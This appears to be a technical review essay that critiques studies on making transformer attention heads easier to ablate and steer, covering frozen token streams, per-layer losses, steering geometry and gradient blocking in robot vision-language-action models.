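Kerce and Fox trained four models on two million samples from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model has six layers, numbered 0 to 5, with six heads each. "Dense" parts can mix information from all heads, while "independent" parts keep each head's slice separate.

| Model | Token stream | Attention | Feed-forward | Parameters | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
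| Standard | Ordinary | Dense | Dense | 22.2 million | 1.811 | – |
| Dense frozen | Frozen | Dense | Dense | 21.2 million | 1.840 | 1.6% |
| Late Fusion | Frozen | Independent | Dense | 18.5 million | 1.906 | 5.2% |
| Fully factored | Frozen | Independent | Independent | 13.4 million | 2.102 | 16.0% |

They recommend the Late Fusion Architecture, so named because the model combines the two streams for prediction only at the output.

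Each model adds one restriction to the previous model, but the models also get smaller. The fully factored model has 40% fewer parameters than the standard one, so its weaker performance may be partly due to its smaller size.

The difference between dense and independent attention is also unclear. According to the appendix, all three frozen models pass values and head outputs through unchanged, so they have no value or output matrices that could be dense or independent. Yet the dense frozen model has 2.7 million more parameters than Late Fusion. A full set of those matrices would add only 1.8 million, so the models must also differ in some other way.

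### Measuring position and meaning

The main test uses sentences such as "Tim saw a box and a key. He used it." Here "it" should refer to the key, which is a tool, in whichever order the nouns appear. A head that simply favours recent words will attend to the last noun.

The Token-Position Dependence Score measures how much a head's attention to the right noun changes with word order. If $a$ is the attention weight from the pronoun to that noun, the score for a head is

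$$\mathrm{PDS} = \left|\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} a^{(k)}_{\text{last}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} a^{(k)}_{\text{first}}\right|$$

where $K$ is the number of sentence pairs, and "last" and "first" give the position of the right noun. For example, head 3 in layer 4 of the Late Fusion model gave "key" a weight of 0.303 in one order and 0.409 in the other, a difference of 0.106. Kerce and Fox call a head a recency head if its score is above 0.075, which is one standard deviation above the average for the standard model.

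They then suppress the recency heads by multiplying each head's output by a gate $g$ between 0 and 1. The Semantic Preference Score measures the collateral damage as the average difference between the attention the pronoun gives to the tool and to the container:

$$\mathrm{SPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(a^{(m)}_{\text{tool}} - a^{(m)}_{\text{container}}\right)$$

Here $M$ is 58 prompts. This makes sense if both word orders are equally common. A head that always favours the later noun raises the score in one order and lowers it by the same amount in the other, so removing it should leave the average unchanged. If the average falls, the suppressed heads were also helping the model prefer the tool.

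Cohen's $d$ expresses the change relative to how much the scores vary between prompts:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{after}} - \mu_{\text{before}}}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}$$

By convention, a value of 0.2 in either direction is small and 0.5 is medium. Kerce and Fox treat a value near zero as evidence that position and meaning are separate.

Their last measure, stability, is the share of heads that prefer the same noun in both word orders.

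### The reported results

The table gives the main results for three of the models. The gates were fully closed in the suppression test.

| | Standard | Late Fusion | Fully factored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest position-dependence score in the last layer | 0.058 | 0.276 | 0.032 |
| Recency heads suppressed | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Cohen's $d$ after suppression | −0.298 | −0.158 | −0.672 |
| Average stability | 19% | 42% | 11% |

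Late Fusion had the smallest $d$ even though it lost the most heads. Kerce and Fox also closed the gates gradually on equal numbers of heads in each model. When they suppressed only the most position-dependent head, the preference score rose by about 0.002 in Late Fusion and fell by about 0.008 in the standard model. The Late Fusion curve was nearly straight, while the other models' scores dropped sharply with the gates still at 0.75.

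They conclude that Late Fusion causes 4.2 times less collateral damage than "entangled baselines". That figure comes from comparing it with the fully factored model, which also has a frozen stream. Late Fusion's $d$ is 1.9 times smaller than that of the standard model, the only one with an ordinary stream.

### Position-dependent heads in both models

The comparison between 0.276 and 0.058 covers only the last layer. A map of all 36 heads shows that the standard model has a head in layer 1 that scores 0.19 and another in layer 4 that scores 0.12. The difference between the two models' highest scores is therefore much smaller, 0.28 against 0.19. A researcher can suppress a head in any layer, as long as they know where it is.

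The map also shows that the recency heads include some of the heads that best follow meaning. Head 3 in layer 4 is Kerce and Fox's main example of a head that follows meaning regardless of position. It picked the right noun in 48.3% of their pronoun tests, and no other head in the model scored higher. But its position-dependence score is 0.23, so it was one of the seven heads they suppressed. Two of the other suppressed heads are also on their list of heads that preferred the same noun in both orders.

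The standard model has the same overlap. Its best head for pronouns, with 46.9% accuracy, is also its most position-dependent head. By these measures, neither model clearly separates the two functions.

Part of the problem is that the score rises with how strongly a head attends to the nouns. A head that ignores both nouns scores zero, regardless of how it would treat position elsewhere. This also weakens one of the controls, in which Kerce and Fox treated the lowest-scoring heads as "semantic" and suppressed them, because some of those heads may have had nothing to do with the task.

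In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) classify heads more carefully. They say a head acts positionally if its attention scores stay in place when the words are rearranged, and symbolically if the scores move with the words. They prove that a head can do both on the same input only if it gives all the earlier words the same score. To measure the two behaviors, they swap blocks of text in a prompt and rate each head separately for each one. These ratings would show how positionally and how symbolically a head such as head 3 in layer 4 acts.

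### Are the heads more specialised?

Kerce and Fox also argue that Late Fusion concentrates its pronoun heads in layers 3 and 4, where researchers can easily find them. They compare its five best heads with the heads at the same positions in the standard model, and the standard model's heads do much worse. But heads in the same layer start out interchangeable, so head 3 in one model has no special relation to head 3 in another. The two models' best heads are almost equally accurate.

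Late Fusion also has 12 pronoun heads that exceed 30% accuracy, compared with 7 in the standard model. The extra heads may help the model, but they may also act as backups, which could make single heads harder to control.

The stability results are more favourable to Late Fusion, though they come from only three sentence pairs. The percentages have different denominators, so one stable head counts as 25% in one of the standard model's results and 12.5% in another. Counting heads avoids this problem and makes Late Fusion look better, with three to six stable heads per pair compared with one in the standard model.

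### A small effect size can hide a large loss

Suppression lowered Late Fusion's preference score for the tool from 0.0058 to 0.0008, a loss of 86%. The fully factored model's score fell from 0.0201 to 0.0068, a loss of 66%, but was still higher than the intact Late Fusion model's score.

Cohen's $d$ gives the opposite ranking partly because it divides by the spread of the scores. The published figures imply a spread of about 0.032 for Late Fusion and 0.020 for the fully factored model. If Late Fusion had had the smaller spread, its $d$ would have been about −0.25.

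Strong recency heads can increase the spread, because they push the score up in one word order and down in the other. If the average preference falls by 0.005 in two models, $d$ is −0.5 in a model with a spread of 0.01, but only −0.17 in a model where word order increases the spread to 0.03. The model with the stronger position heads can therefore score better on $d$ even though both lost the same amount.

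The percentages are also a weak test of whether Late Fusion's preference survives, because the model had almost no measured preference to begin with. Its original score means that the tool received only about half a percentage point more attention than the container. Treating the 58 prompts as independent gives a standard error of about 0.004, so the score was not clearly above zero.

The preference score also conflicts with stability. The fully factored model had the higher preference score but no stable heads in two of the three sentence pairs. Kerce and Fox interpret this as pure recency bias.

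Both measures use attention weights, which don't show what the model will predict. As *HydraHead* (2026) points out, a head may attend strongly to a word, but later parts of the network may override the head. Suppression can also make a head seem less important than it is, because other heads may compensate. In another study, Kerce attributes near-zero ablation effects in a model with a frozen stream to this kind of self-repair.

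Kerce and Fox also do not report how much suppression reduced the models' recency bias, the behaviour they wanted to change. Without that figure, the collateral damage is hard to judge, since an intervention that does very little will also do little harm.

### Why one gating curve is straight

The smooth gating curves seem to show that Late Fusion passes the test of graded control. But a simpler explanation may account for them.

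Reducing a head's output can change attention only in later layers. Late Fusion's most position-dependent head is in the last layer, so gating it can't change any attention weight in the model. Yet its preference score rose by about 0.002. The likely reason is that the score counts the suppressed head's own attention after multiplying it by the gate. In that case,

$$\mathrm{SPS}(g) = S_{\text{other heads}} + g\,S_{\text{gated head}}$$

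and the curve must be a straight line, whatever the model has learned.

The standard model's most position-dependent head is in layer 1, and suppressing it can change how four later layers behave, which can bend the curve. The curves might therefore differ because the heads are at different depths, even if both models are equally entangled. A fair comparison would gate heads at similar depths and measure the final predictions.

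### Which restriction made the difference?

Even if the measurements were sound, they would not show that gradient flow determines interventionability. Kerce and Fox say that freezing the token stream was not enough, because the dense model with a frozen stream developed no specialised heads. They report only that model's loss, with no position-dependence or suppression results, although testing it would be the most direct way to see what freezing the stream does alone.

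They report that specialised heads appeared once attention also became independent. This change alters how the model computes attention, so at face value the comparison supports the explanation they reject. But it also removes gradient paths between heads, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

The fully factored model also counts against the claim. It has the same frozen stream as Late Fusion and even fewer gradient paths between heads, but by Kerce and Fox's preferred measure it suffered the most collateral damage. They respond that too many restrictions prevent a model from learning well. They say a good design needs isolated gradients, independent heads, and dense layers that coordinate the results.

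Under this weaker claim, gradient isolation is necessary but not sufficient. Testing it would require a model with independent heads and an ordinary, unfrozen stream. If its heads were as easy to suppress as Late Fusion's, the frozen stream would be unnecessary.

They would also need a DeBERTa model, but none appears in their list of trained models or their results tables. Two figures with gating curves include a panel labelled "DeBERTa", but the captions discuss the fully factored model, so the label may be a mistake. No identifiable experiment therefore supports the claim that clean interventions are impossible in DeBERTa.

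Kerce and Fox call their work a proof of concept. They acknowledge that it covers only recency bias in small models and that the benefits might not extend to models with billions of parameters. They also leave open whether a frozen stream would work better when combined with disentangled attention.

### Evidence that the form of attention matters

Other studies have changed attention more directly. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, started with trained models and added an on-off gate to every connection between two tokens. If $A_{ij}$ is the gate between tokens $i$ and $j$, the new attention is

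$$\left[A \odot \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)\right]V, \qquad P(A_{ij}=1)=\sigma(q_i\cdot k_j)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability. Further training reduced the number of open gates while keeping the loss close to a set target. GPT-2 ended up using 0.22% of its attention connections, with a loss of about 3.50 compared with 3.48 before. The 7-billion-parameter model OLMo used 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

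The researchers then looked for the smallest set of components that accounted for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer on a task. The sparse models needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components, which should make it easier to find what to change. But the penalty on open gates changed both the training signal and the attention. The researchers also didn't measure whether changing the components used for one task would affect other tasks.

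*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies a simplified mathematical model of attention. With ordinary softmax, a head must attend to something even when nothing in the input is useful, which adds noise. With two alternative formulas that reduce this noise, the heads became more specialised. Removing heads that the task needed then did more damage than with ordinary softmax, which suggests less redundancy. So the formula for attention weights can change how strongly a model depends on particular heads, at least in this simple setting.

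The form of attention can also limit which tasks a head can do. Urrutia and colleagues trained a small transformer with one head and rotary positions, and controlled how fast the rotation angles could change with distance. The head could do a purely positional task only with relatively fast rotations, while a task that depended on the words worked best with slow ones. The experiment changed the attention score and measured task performance, but did not test editing after training.

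Together with the simplification experiments on S-D attention, these studies make it likely that the form of attention matters. They don't show that it matters more than gradient flow, because changing the attention formula also changes the gradients.

### The best case for gradient flow

The strongest evidence that gradient flow matters more comes from gradient routing. In the tree-story experiment by Cloud and colleagues, controlling where gradients flowed made part of the model removable without any change to attention. However, that experiment used labelled data to choose the gradient masks, whereas a frozen stream uses no labels and applies the same restriction to every example.

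*Stream separation improves Bregman conditioning in transformers* (Kerce, 2026) provides the best evidence about separate streams. It compares models with and without separate streams, and with and without a training signal at every layer. All four combinations have the same vocabulary and number of parameters, which avoids the size differences in the Late Fusion study.

The study concerns steering, whose effect depends on a matrix that describes how small changes in the model's internal state alter the predicted words:

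$$H(\lambda) = \mathrm{Cov}[\gamma \mid \lambda]$$

Here $\lambda$ is the internal state, and $\gamma$ is the output vector of a word drawn from the model's predictions. If $H$ is very uneven, pushing the state towards one concept can also raise the probability of unrelated words.

In the middle layers of standard models, $H$ had an effective rank of only 8 in a space of 516 dimensions, so changes in most directions had little effect on predictions. Separate streams raised the effective rank by up to 22, even without the extra training signals, and those signals helped less than the streams did. A related measure of the geometry predicted how well steering worked at each layer.

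This supports the view that separate streams make a model easier to steer. But the study doesn't compare different forms of attention, and separating the streams changes both the forward pass and the gradients, so it's unclear which change improved the geometry.

### An experiment that could decide

A direct test would use four models, one for each combination of two kinds of gradient flow and two kinds of attention. The table shows made-up figures for the collateral damage each explanation predicts.

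| Model | Only gradients matter | Only attention matters | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled gradients, standard attention | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Coupled gradients, disentangled attention | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Blocked gradients, standard attention | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Blocked gradients, disentangled attention | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Kerce and Fox's original claim predicts the first column of results. In the last column, blocking gradients helps only when the model also has disentangled attention. Comparing just two of the models would not show this.

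The blocked models should use stop-gradients instead of a frozen stream, because stop-gradients leave the forward pass unchanged. Each stop-gradient would apply where a later head reads an earlier layer's output as a value. A fifth model with a real frozen stream would show how much changing the forward pass adds.

Disentangled attention would compute the attention score with DeBERTa's separate content and position terms and leave the values unchanged. Because DeBERTa's position matrices add parameters, the standard models would need slightly wider feed-forward layers to match the parameter count. A further version could block the gradients that cross between DeBERTa's terms, because those gradients couple position to content even if the gradients through the values are blocked.

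The comparison by Monea and colleagues shows how to control the other conditions. Their models had the same number of parameters and the same training settings, saw the same data in the same order, and differed only in which tokens could attend to which. A test of interventionability would also need to measure the gradients directly, as they did, because gradients can flow around a block by other routes.

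The intervention should aim for the same change in behaviour in every model. Researchers could choose recency heads using one set of prompts, then gate them until recency bias on new prompts fell by half. They could measure the damage in the model's predictions, for example by comparing the probabilities of "key" and "box" after "Tim saw a box and a key. He used the". They should report the raw changes as well as Cohen's $d$, and repeat the test with randomly chosen heads.

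Each of the four designs would also need several training runs with different random starting weights, called seeds. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 versions of small GPT-style models, most 50 times. They matched each head with the most similar head in the same layer of another run and compared their attention patterns. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was close to 1.0 in layer 1 but only about 0.70 in layer 5.

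Heads in the middle layers varied most, and deeper models varied more. Kerce and Fox report no repeated runs, so a new seed might change which heads specialise or how many do. Each model has about 20 million parameters, so ten runs of each design would mean training only 40 small models.

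## Does a separate training signal at every layer make heads easier to control?

A frozen token stream can change both what a network computes and which gradients reach its weights, so it is hard to tell which change matters. Per-layer supervision trains every layer, not only the last, to predict the next token. It changes the gradients but not the steps that produce the final answer. Comparing models trained with and without it can therefore test whether gradients alone make a component easier to control.

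### A loss at every layer

An ordinary transformer makes a prediction only from the output of its last layer. Kerce applies the same output layer to the state after every layer, so a six-layer model makes six predictions of each token. The training loss combines them:

$$L = \ell_5 + \lambda\sum_{k=0}^{4} w_k\,\ell_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{k+1}{6}, \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

Here $\ell_k$ is the loss on the prediction made after layer $k$. The weights $w_k$ rise with depth because early layers have less information to base a prediction on.

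The weights $\theta_j$ of layer $j$ can affect only the predictions made at that layer or later. Their gradient is therefore

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_j} = \frac{\partial \ell_5}{\partial\theta_j} + 0.1\sum_{k=j}^{4} w_k\,\frac{\partial \ell_k}{\partial\theta_j}$$

| Layer | Weight on its own prediction | Total weight of the extra losses that train it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.017 | 0.250 |
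| 1 | 0.033 | 0.233 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.067 | 0.150 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

Kerce describes the training signal at each depth as independent, but nothing blocks the gradients between layers, so the loss at layer 4 also trains layers 0 to 3. In total, five extra losses train the first layer and none trains the last.

Earlier work in image recognition also used separate training signals within a network. *Training Deeper Convolutional Networks with Deep Supervision* (2015) describes the deeply supervised networks of Lee and colleagues, which put a classifier on every hidden layer and add its loss to the final layer's loss. *Putting An End to End-to-End* (2019) goes further with gradient-isolated modules, each of which learns from its own objective and passes no gradients to the others.

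### Does gradient starvation produce backups?

Kerce explains why this should help in terms of gradient starvation, which *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) describes in classifiers. When a network learns one useful feature quickly, it soon classifies most examples correctly, and the gradient that could have taught it other features shrinks. With the usual loss, an example's gradient is proportional to one minus the probability of the right answer. If one feature raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.98, the gradient becomes 25 times smaller.

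In the simplest demonstration, a network with 500 hidden units had to separate two curved groups of points. When a small gap let a nearly straight boundary separate the groups, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training didn't change this.

Kerce argues that gradient starvation makes later layers develop backup pathways instead of distinct functions, and that a separate loss at each layer prevents this. But starvation seems to predict the opposite, because once one pathway handles an example, a second pathway for the same job should also get little gradient. Absorption in gradient routing works the same way. Pezeshki and colleagues countered starvation with a penalty on large outputs, which made their network use both coordinates and so gave it more ways to reach an answer.

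Per-layer losses might still reduce duplication for another reason. They push early layers to predict whatever they can, which leaves later layers with little gradient for those tokens and makes them less likely to learn the same thing again. In that case, starvation would help remove backups. Testing either explanation would require tracking when backups form during training, which Kerce didn't do.

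Kerce measured the layer at which each prediction settled. With per-layer losses, 26% of predictions had reached their final form by the second layer, compared with 5% in the control model. The per-layer losses reward early settling almost directly. The comparison also puts the control at a disadvantage, because its early layers were never trained to produce representations the output layer could read, and they may contain the answer in another form.

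### Two models that differ only in the loss

Both models have six layers of six heads, a frozen token stream and gated heads, and they trained on the same school texts with the same settings. A gated head, a design that Kerce takes from Zihan Qiu and colleagues, multiplies its output by numbers between 0 and 1:

$$y_h = g_h \odot (A_hV_h), \qquad g_h = \sigma(Q_hW_h + b_h)$$

$A_hV_h$ is the head's usual output, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The model computes the gate $g_h$ from the head's query, so the gate differs from token to token. If the usual output is (2, 4) and the gate is (0.5, 0.1), the head outputs (1, 0.4). The gradient reaching the usual output shrinks by the same factors, so a gate near zero also limits how much that token changes the head's value weights. Both models have these gates, so the gates alone can't explain a difference between the models.

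Kerce used attention patterns to pick out two "entity" heads, which follow mentions of people and things, and two "anchor" heads, which attend to grammatical markers. Kerce then removed each pair and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. The capitalisation cases test whether the model keeps the capitalisation used earlier in the text. The gender cases require a pronoun that matches the gender of a person mentioned earlier. The Winograd cases require some knowledge of the world, as in "The trophy didn't fit in the case because it was too big", where "it" must be the trophy.

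| Task | Cases | Heads removed | With per-layer losses | Control | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation | 8 | Entity | −11.4 points | −2.1 points | 5.4 |
| Gender | 16 | Anchor | −2.0 points | −0.3 points | 6.7 |
| Winograd | 50 | Entity | +1.15 points | +0.05 points | 23 |

Kerce also scaled the entity heads from 0 to 1.5 times their normal strength. In the model with per-layer losses, capitalisation rose smoothly with the scale, over a range 4.3 times as wide as in the control model. This is better evidence of graded control than the gating curves for Late Fusion, because it measures the model's predictions rather than its attention weights. However, Kerce doesn't report how other behaviour changed with the scale.

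### How reliable are these figures?

The capitalisation result in Kerce's main table, an average of −11.4 points, comes from only eight cases, so a single answer that lost 91 points could produce all of it. A heat map of the same ablation gives −2.7, and the control's figure also changes, from −2.1 in the table to −0.7 in the heat map. One set of figures may measure something other than the raw probability, but Kerce doesn't explain the difference.

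The ratio of 23 for the Winograd cases means very little. The 95% confidence interval for the average effect runs from −0.38 to 3.12 points with per-layer losses and from −0.12 to 0.23 points in the control. Both intervals include zero, so there is no clear evidence that removing these heads changes the average in either model, and the ratio of two such effects can take almost any value.

The spread of the effects is more informative. Its standard deviation was 6.32 points with per-layer losses and 0.63 in the control, so removing the heads changed individual answers much more in the model with per-layer losses. Kerce interprets this as a sign that the model's separate circuits have become visible, but doesn't report the probability each model gave the correct answers before the ablation. If the control gave an answer a probability of only 1%, no ablation could lower it by more than one point.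 The confidence interval also extends further above the average than below it, so a few answers with large gains may account for much of the spread.

Kerce trained one model of each kind. Heads can vary considerably between runs of the same design, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

### A bigger effect can have bigger side effects

A larger ablation effect shows that the model relies more on a head, but not that the head affects only one task. Suppose removing a head lowers the score on the target task by 1 point and on another task by 0.5. If per-layer losses increased these drops to 5 and 2.5 points, the effect would be five times as large but no more selective.

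The heat map is the only evidence on selectivity. It gives these changes, in percentage points:

| Heads removed | Model | Capitalisation | Gender | Winograd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Per-layer losses | −2.7 | −0.2 | +1.1 |
| Entity | Control | −0.7 | −3.3 | 0.0 |
| Anchor | Per-layer losses | – | −2.0 | +0.3 |
| Anchor | Control | – | −0.3 | +0.3 |

With per-layer losses, the entity heads affect capitalisation but hardly affect gender, which is the pattern a developer would want. Kerce also reports that the anchor heads barely affect capitalisation, but the map gives no number for this.

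In the control, the two heads with the same numbers affect gender nearly five times as much as capitalisation, and their effect on gender is the largest in the map. Kerce calls this entanglement, but a simpler reading is that they are the control's gender heads. Comparing each model's most important pair of heads for gender reverses the direction of the 6.7 ratio, because the control loses 3.3 points and the model with per-layer losses loses 2.0.

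The comparison is flawed because heads with the same number in two separately trained models needn't correspond, which was also a problem in the Late Fusion study. The control model might handle capitalisation in heads that Kerce didn't remove. A fair test would find the most important heads separately in each model using one set of examples, then ablate them on another.

### Did the control repair itself?

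Kerce attributes the control's small effects to self-repair. But all the heads tested are in the last layer, so no later attention layer can compensate. Only that layer's feed-forward part and the final normalisation come after them.

They could still do some repair, since McGrath and colleagues found that late feed-forward layers respond to ablations. But the heads may also contribute little. Distinguishing the two requires comparing a head's direct contribution with the total effect of removing it, and Kerce measured only the total effect. A small effect could also mean that another head suppresses the one removed, which Kadem and Zheng note can make a head look redundant.

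The choice of layer also makes clean edits easier in both models. Kadem and Zheng report that removing early heads causes failures in the later heads that depend on them, while removing late heads has more local effects. A harder test would remove heads from layers 1 to 3, which the extra losses train directly. The last layer gets no extra loss, so the extra losses can change its heads only indirectly, through the layers below or the embeddings that all the predictions share.

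If the control repairs itself, a frozen token stream isn't enough to prevent self-repair. But both of these models compute their values from the sum of the two streams, so apart from the gates they are ordinary transformers. The control therefore can't show what happens when values come from the frozen stream alone.

### What redundancy protects against

Even if per-layer losses do remove backups, this has a downside. Kerce acknowledges that the control model's overlapping pathways may make it more robust, and describes a basic trade-off between interpretability and redundancy. If a head and its backup each fail on 10% of inputs, independently of each other, both fail on only 1%. But the backup also makes the behaviour harder for a developer to switch off.

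Redundancy also protects against deliberate damage. If a model's refusals depended on two heads with no backup, anyone with the weights could remove them by deleting those heads. A developer might therefore want little redundancy in a dangerous skill and a lot in a safeguard, but per-layer losses apply to the whole network.

A backup head can compensate when another head fails, but two heads that rely on the same misleading feature will fail together. Pezeshki and colleagues address this second problem. A network that relies on one feature can be confident on its training data and still fail when small changes or new data make that feature unreliable. Using several different features protects against this, but extra copies of one feature don't. Kerce didn't test either kind of robustness.

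Per-layer losses also take more computation. In this small model, the output layer has 50,257 × 384 weights, about 19.3 million, while each transformer layer has only about 1.8 million. Making six predictions instead of one therefore takes roughly four times as many multiplications per training token. The finished model can skip the extra predictions and use no more computation than usual. Per-layer losses may also reduce accuracy. *Dynamic Hierarchical Mimicking Towards Consistent Optimization Objectives* (2020) warns that attaching simple classifiers to hidden layers can lower the performance of very deep image networks.

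### Why steering one concept moves other words

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief et al., 2026) explains why steering a model towards one concept often changes the scores of unrelated words. A linear probe is a direction $\beta$ used to measure how strongly the state $\lambda$ expresses a concept. Ordinary steering adds $\beta$ to $\lambda$, which raises the score of every word whose output vector points partly along $\beta$, even if the word is unrelated to the concept.

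Suppose a model is completing "He is my" with one of three words, whose output vectors are (−1, 0) for "father", (1, 0) for "mother" and (2, 1) for "friend". The direction (1, 0) separates "mother" from "father", but "friend" lies further along it than "mother" does. The table shows two ways to change the odds of "mother" against "father" by the same amount.

| | "father" | "mother" | "friend" |
|---|---|---|---|
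| Before steering | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Ordinary steering: add (1, 0) to the state | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Dual steering | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.20 |

Ordinary steering mostly produces "friend". Dual steering, the method that Park and colleagues propose, works with the average output vector of the predicted words:

$$\phi(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[\gamma \mid \lambda], \qquad \phi(\lambda_{\text{new}}) = \phi(\lambda) + t\beta$$

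where $\gamma$ is the output vector of a predicted word and $t$ sets the strength. In the example, the second coordinate of this average is the probability of "friend". Moving the average along (1, 0) leaves that coordinate alone, so "friend" stays at 0.20. The state itself has to move by about (1, −2.05).

Park and colleagues prove that dual steering reaches a given probe score with the smallest possible change in the predictions, as measured by KL divergence. If the concept affects only the balance within pairs such as "father" and "mother", dual steering also changes the probabilities of other words the least. In the language model Gemma-3-4B, they steered a verb towards its third-person form after the words "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Ordinary steering gave a good deal of probability to "to" at intermediate steps, while dual steering moved probability directly from words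 such as "maintain" to words such as "maintains".

### Do separate streams make steering more reliable?

The matrix $H$ describes how a small step in the state moves the average $\phi$. Kerce measured it in models with and without separate streams. If $H$ were the same in all directions, ordinary and dual steering would agree. "Bregman conditioning" means how evenly $H$ is spread, and is named after the type of geometry that the softmax creates.

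Separate streams improved the conditioning more than per-layer losses did. But even adding the largest gain in effective rank, 22, to the ordinary transformer's 8 would give under 6% of the available directions, so $H$ remains very uneven despite the large relative improvement. The separation presumably differs from the frozen mode in the ablation study, under which $H$ would not be expected to change.

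The cosine similarity between a concept's direction in the ordinary coordinates and its direction in the dual coordinates predicted how well steering worked at each layer, with a threshold near 0.3. A developer could use this to check a layer before trying to steer there.

### Measuring the right thing in the middle of a network

Park and colleagues derived their results for the final state, from which the model makes its prediction. A push in a middle layer must first pass through the remaining layers. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, include this step. If a small push $\delta$ in a middle layer moves the final state by $J\delta$, the predictions change by approximately

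$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}J^{\top}HJ\,\delta$$

The matrix that matters for steering is therefore $J^{\top}HJ$. It is also uneven, with an effective rank between 2% and 17% of the state's width in GPT-2 small. So an independent study supports the general finding that middle layers respond strongly in only a few directions.

But using $H$ without $J$ can be misleading. Wang and colleagues steered verbs towards three endings, such as "run" to "runs", and compared side effects when the methods had changed the verb form equally. In GPT-2 small, leaving out $J$ multiplied the typical disturbance to other words by 1.35 to 2.72, depending on the layer. At three of the four layers, this was worse than making no correction. Their version without $J$ computes $H$ from the final state, while Kerce computes it from the middle state, but both leave out the later layers. A more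 even $H$ is therefore weak evidence by itself that steering at a middle layer won't disturb other words. Kerce's finding that the cosine predicts steering success is better evidence.

Per-layer losses make $H$ more meaningful in one respect, because they train each middle layer to make real predictions through the output layer, but the final prediction still depends on what later layers do with the state.

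*FishBack* also reduced side effects in existing models without retraining them, by correcting the steering direction with the full matrix. Without the correction, the typical disturbance was 1.30 times as large in GPT-2 small, and 1.79 and 2.45 times as large in the early and middle layers of two 8-billion-parameter models. The correction made no significant difference in the deepest layers tested in those two models. The correction needs a few hundred partial runs of the model for each steered text, and the tests covered only verb forms.

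## What changes when only the backward pass between two streams is altered?

Per-layer losses add new gradients to a network. A cleaner test is to keep, block or redirect a gradient that already runs from one part of a network to another. Unlike in the Late Fusion comparison, the forward pass stays the same, so the models start with identical predictions and differ only in what they learn from their errors.

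The forward passes match only until the first update. After that, the weights and outputs differ, but the changed gradient is still the original cause. Gradient routing is similar, but its masks depend on the data, whereas these experiments mostly apply one rule to every example.

### Protecting a language model from an untrained module

Vision-language-action models control robots using camera images and written instructions. Developers usually start with a backbone, a model already trained on images and text. They then add an action expert, a smaller network that turns the backbone's internal state into movements. The action expert starts with random weights, and its gradients can damage what the backbone has already learned.

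Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, put a stop-gradient wherever the action expert reads from the backbone. If $b$ marks the backbone, $a$ marks the action expert and $\mathrm{sg}$ is the stop-gradient, the attention output for the action tokens is

$$E_a = P_{ab}\,\mathrm{sg}(V_b) + P_{aa}V_a, \qquad [P_{ab},\,P_{aa}] = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl([\,Q_a\,\mathrm{sg}(K_b)^{\top},\; Q_aK_a^{\top}\,]\bigr)$$

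The method blocks gradients through both the keys $K_b$ and the values $V_b$, because blocking only the values would let gradients reach the backbone through the keys. The queries $Q_a$ still train, so the action expert can learn which backbone tokens to attend to but can't change what those tokens contain. The backbone and the action expert have separate weights, and no backbone token attends to an action token. The action loss therefore gives the backbone a gradient of exactly zero, as *FineART* (2026) derives for a later robot model.

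The backbone must still learn about robots. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out that the action expert receives the scene only through the backbone, so it can't use anything the backbone fails to represent. To teach the backbone, Driess and colleagues train it to predict the same movements as discrete tokens, alongside image and text tasks. They think blocking the gradient makes sense only if the backbone has this training signal of its own. Freezing the backbone completely gave 0% performance.

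### How much of the benefit comes from blocking?

An earlier model, π0, needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to clear a table equally well. But π0 also lacked the discrete movement tokens and the image and text data. π0-FAST, which predicts discrete tokens and has no action expert, learned about as quickly as the insulated model, so the speed probably comes from the tokens rather than the stop-gradient.

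The fairer comparison is with the same model without the stop-gradient. That model had trouble following instructions when the task was to put objects in a drawer. It did well at clearing a table when trained on data from one type of robot, but completed less of the task when the data came from many types. It could follow instructions well if its training included general image and text data. Blocking the gradient is therefore one way to protect the backbone's knowledge, and continuing to train it on the original kind of data is another.

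The gains were smaller on standard benchmarks. On real tabletop tasks from the DROID benchmark, the insulated model scored 0.55 ± 0.09 and π0 scored 0.49 ± 0.09, so the ranges overlap. On four sets of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, both averaged about 94% success. The other real-robot tests used only ten trials per task for each model. Predicting both kinds of movement increased the computation needed for training by about 20%.

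Later developers have adopted the method. *LabVLA* (2026), which describes a model for laboratory robots, reports that training the backbone directly on the action loss made its representations less reliable. The November 2026 survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* presents knowledge insulation as a refinement that works with several designs.

### Keeping, blocking or shuffling the same gradient

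*Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (September 2026) reports the most controlled experiment. The researchers trained a small image encoder to predict how each part of a scene would change over the next 24 frames. They divided each image into 64 patches and added 64 special tokens, which read the patches through attention and made the predictions. The position encoding led each special token to attend mostly to its corresponding patch.

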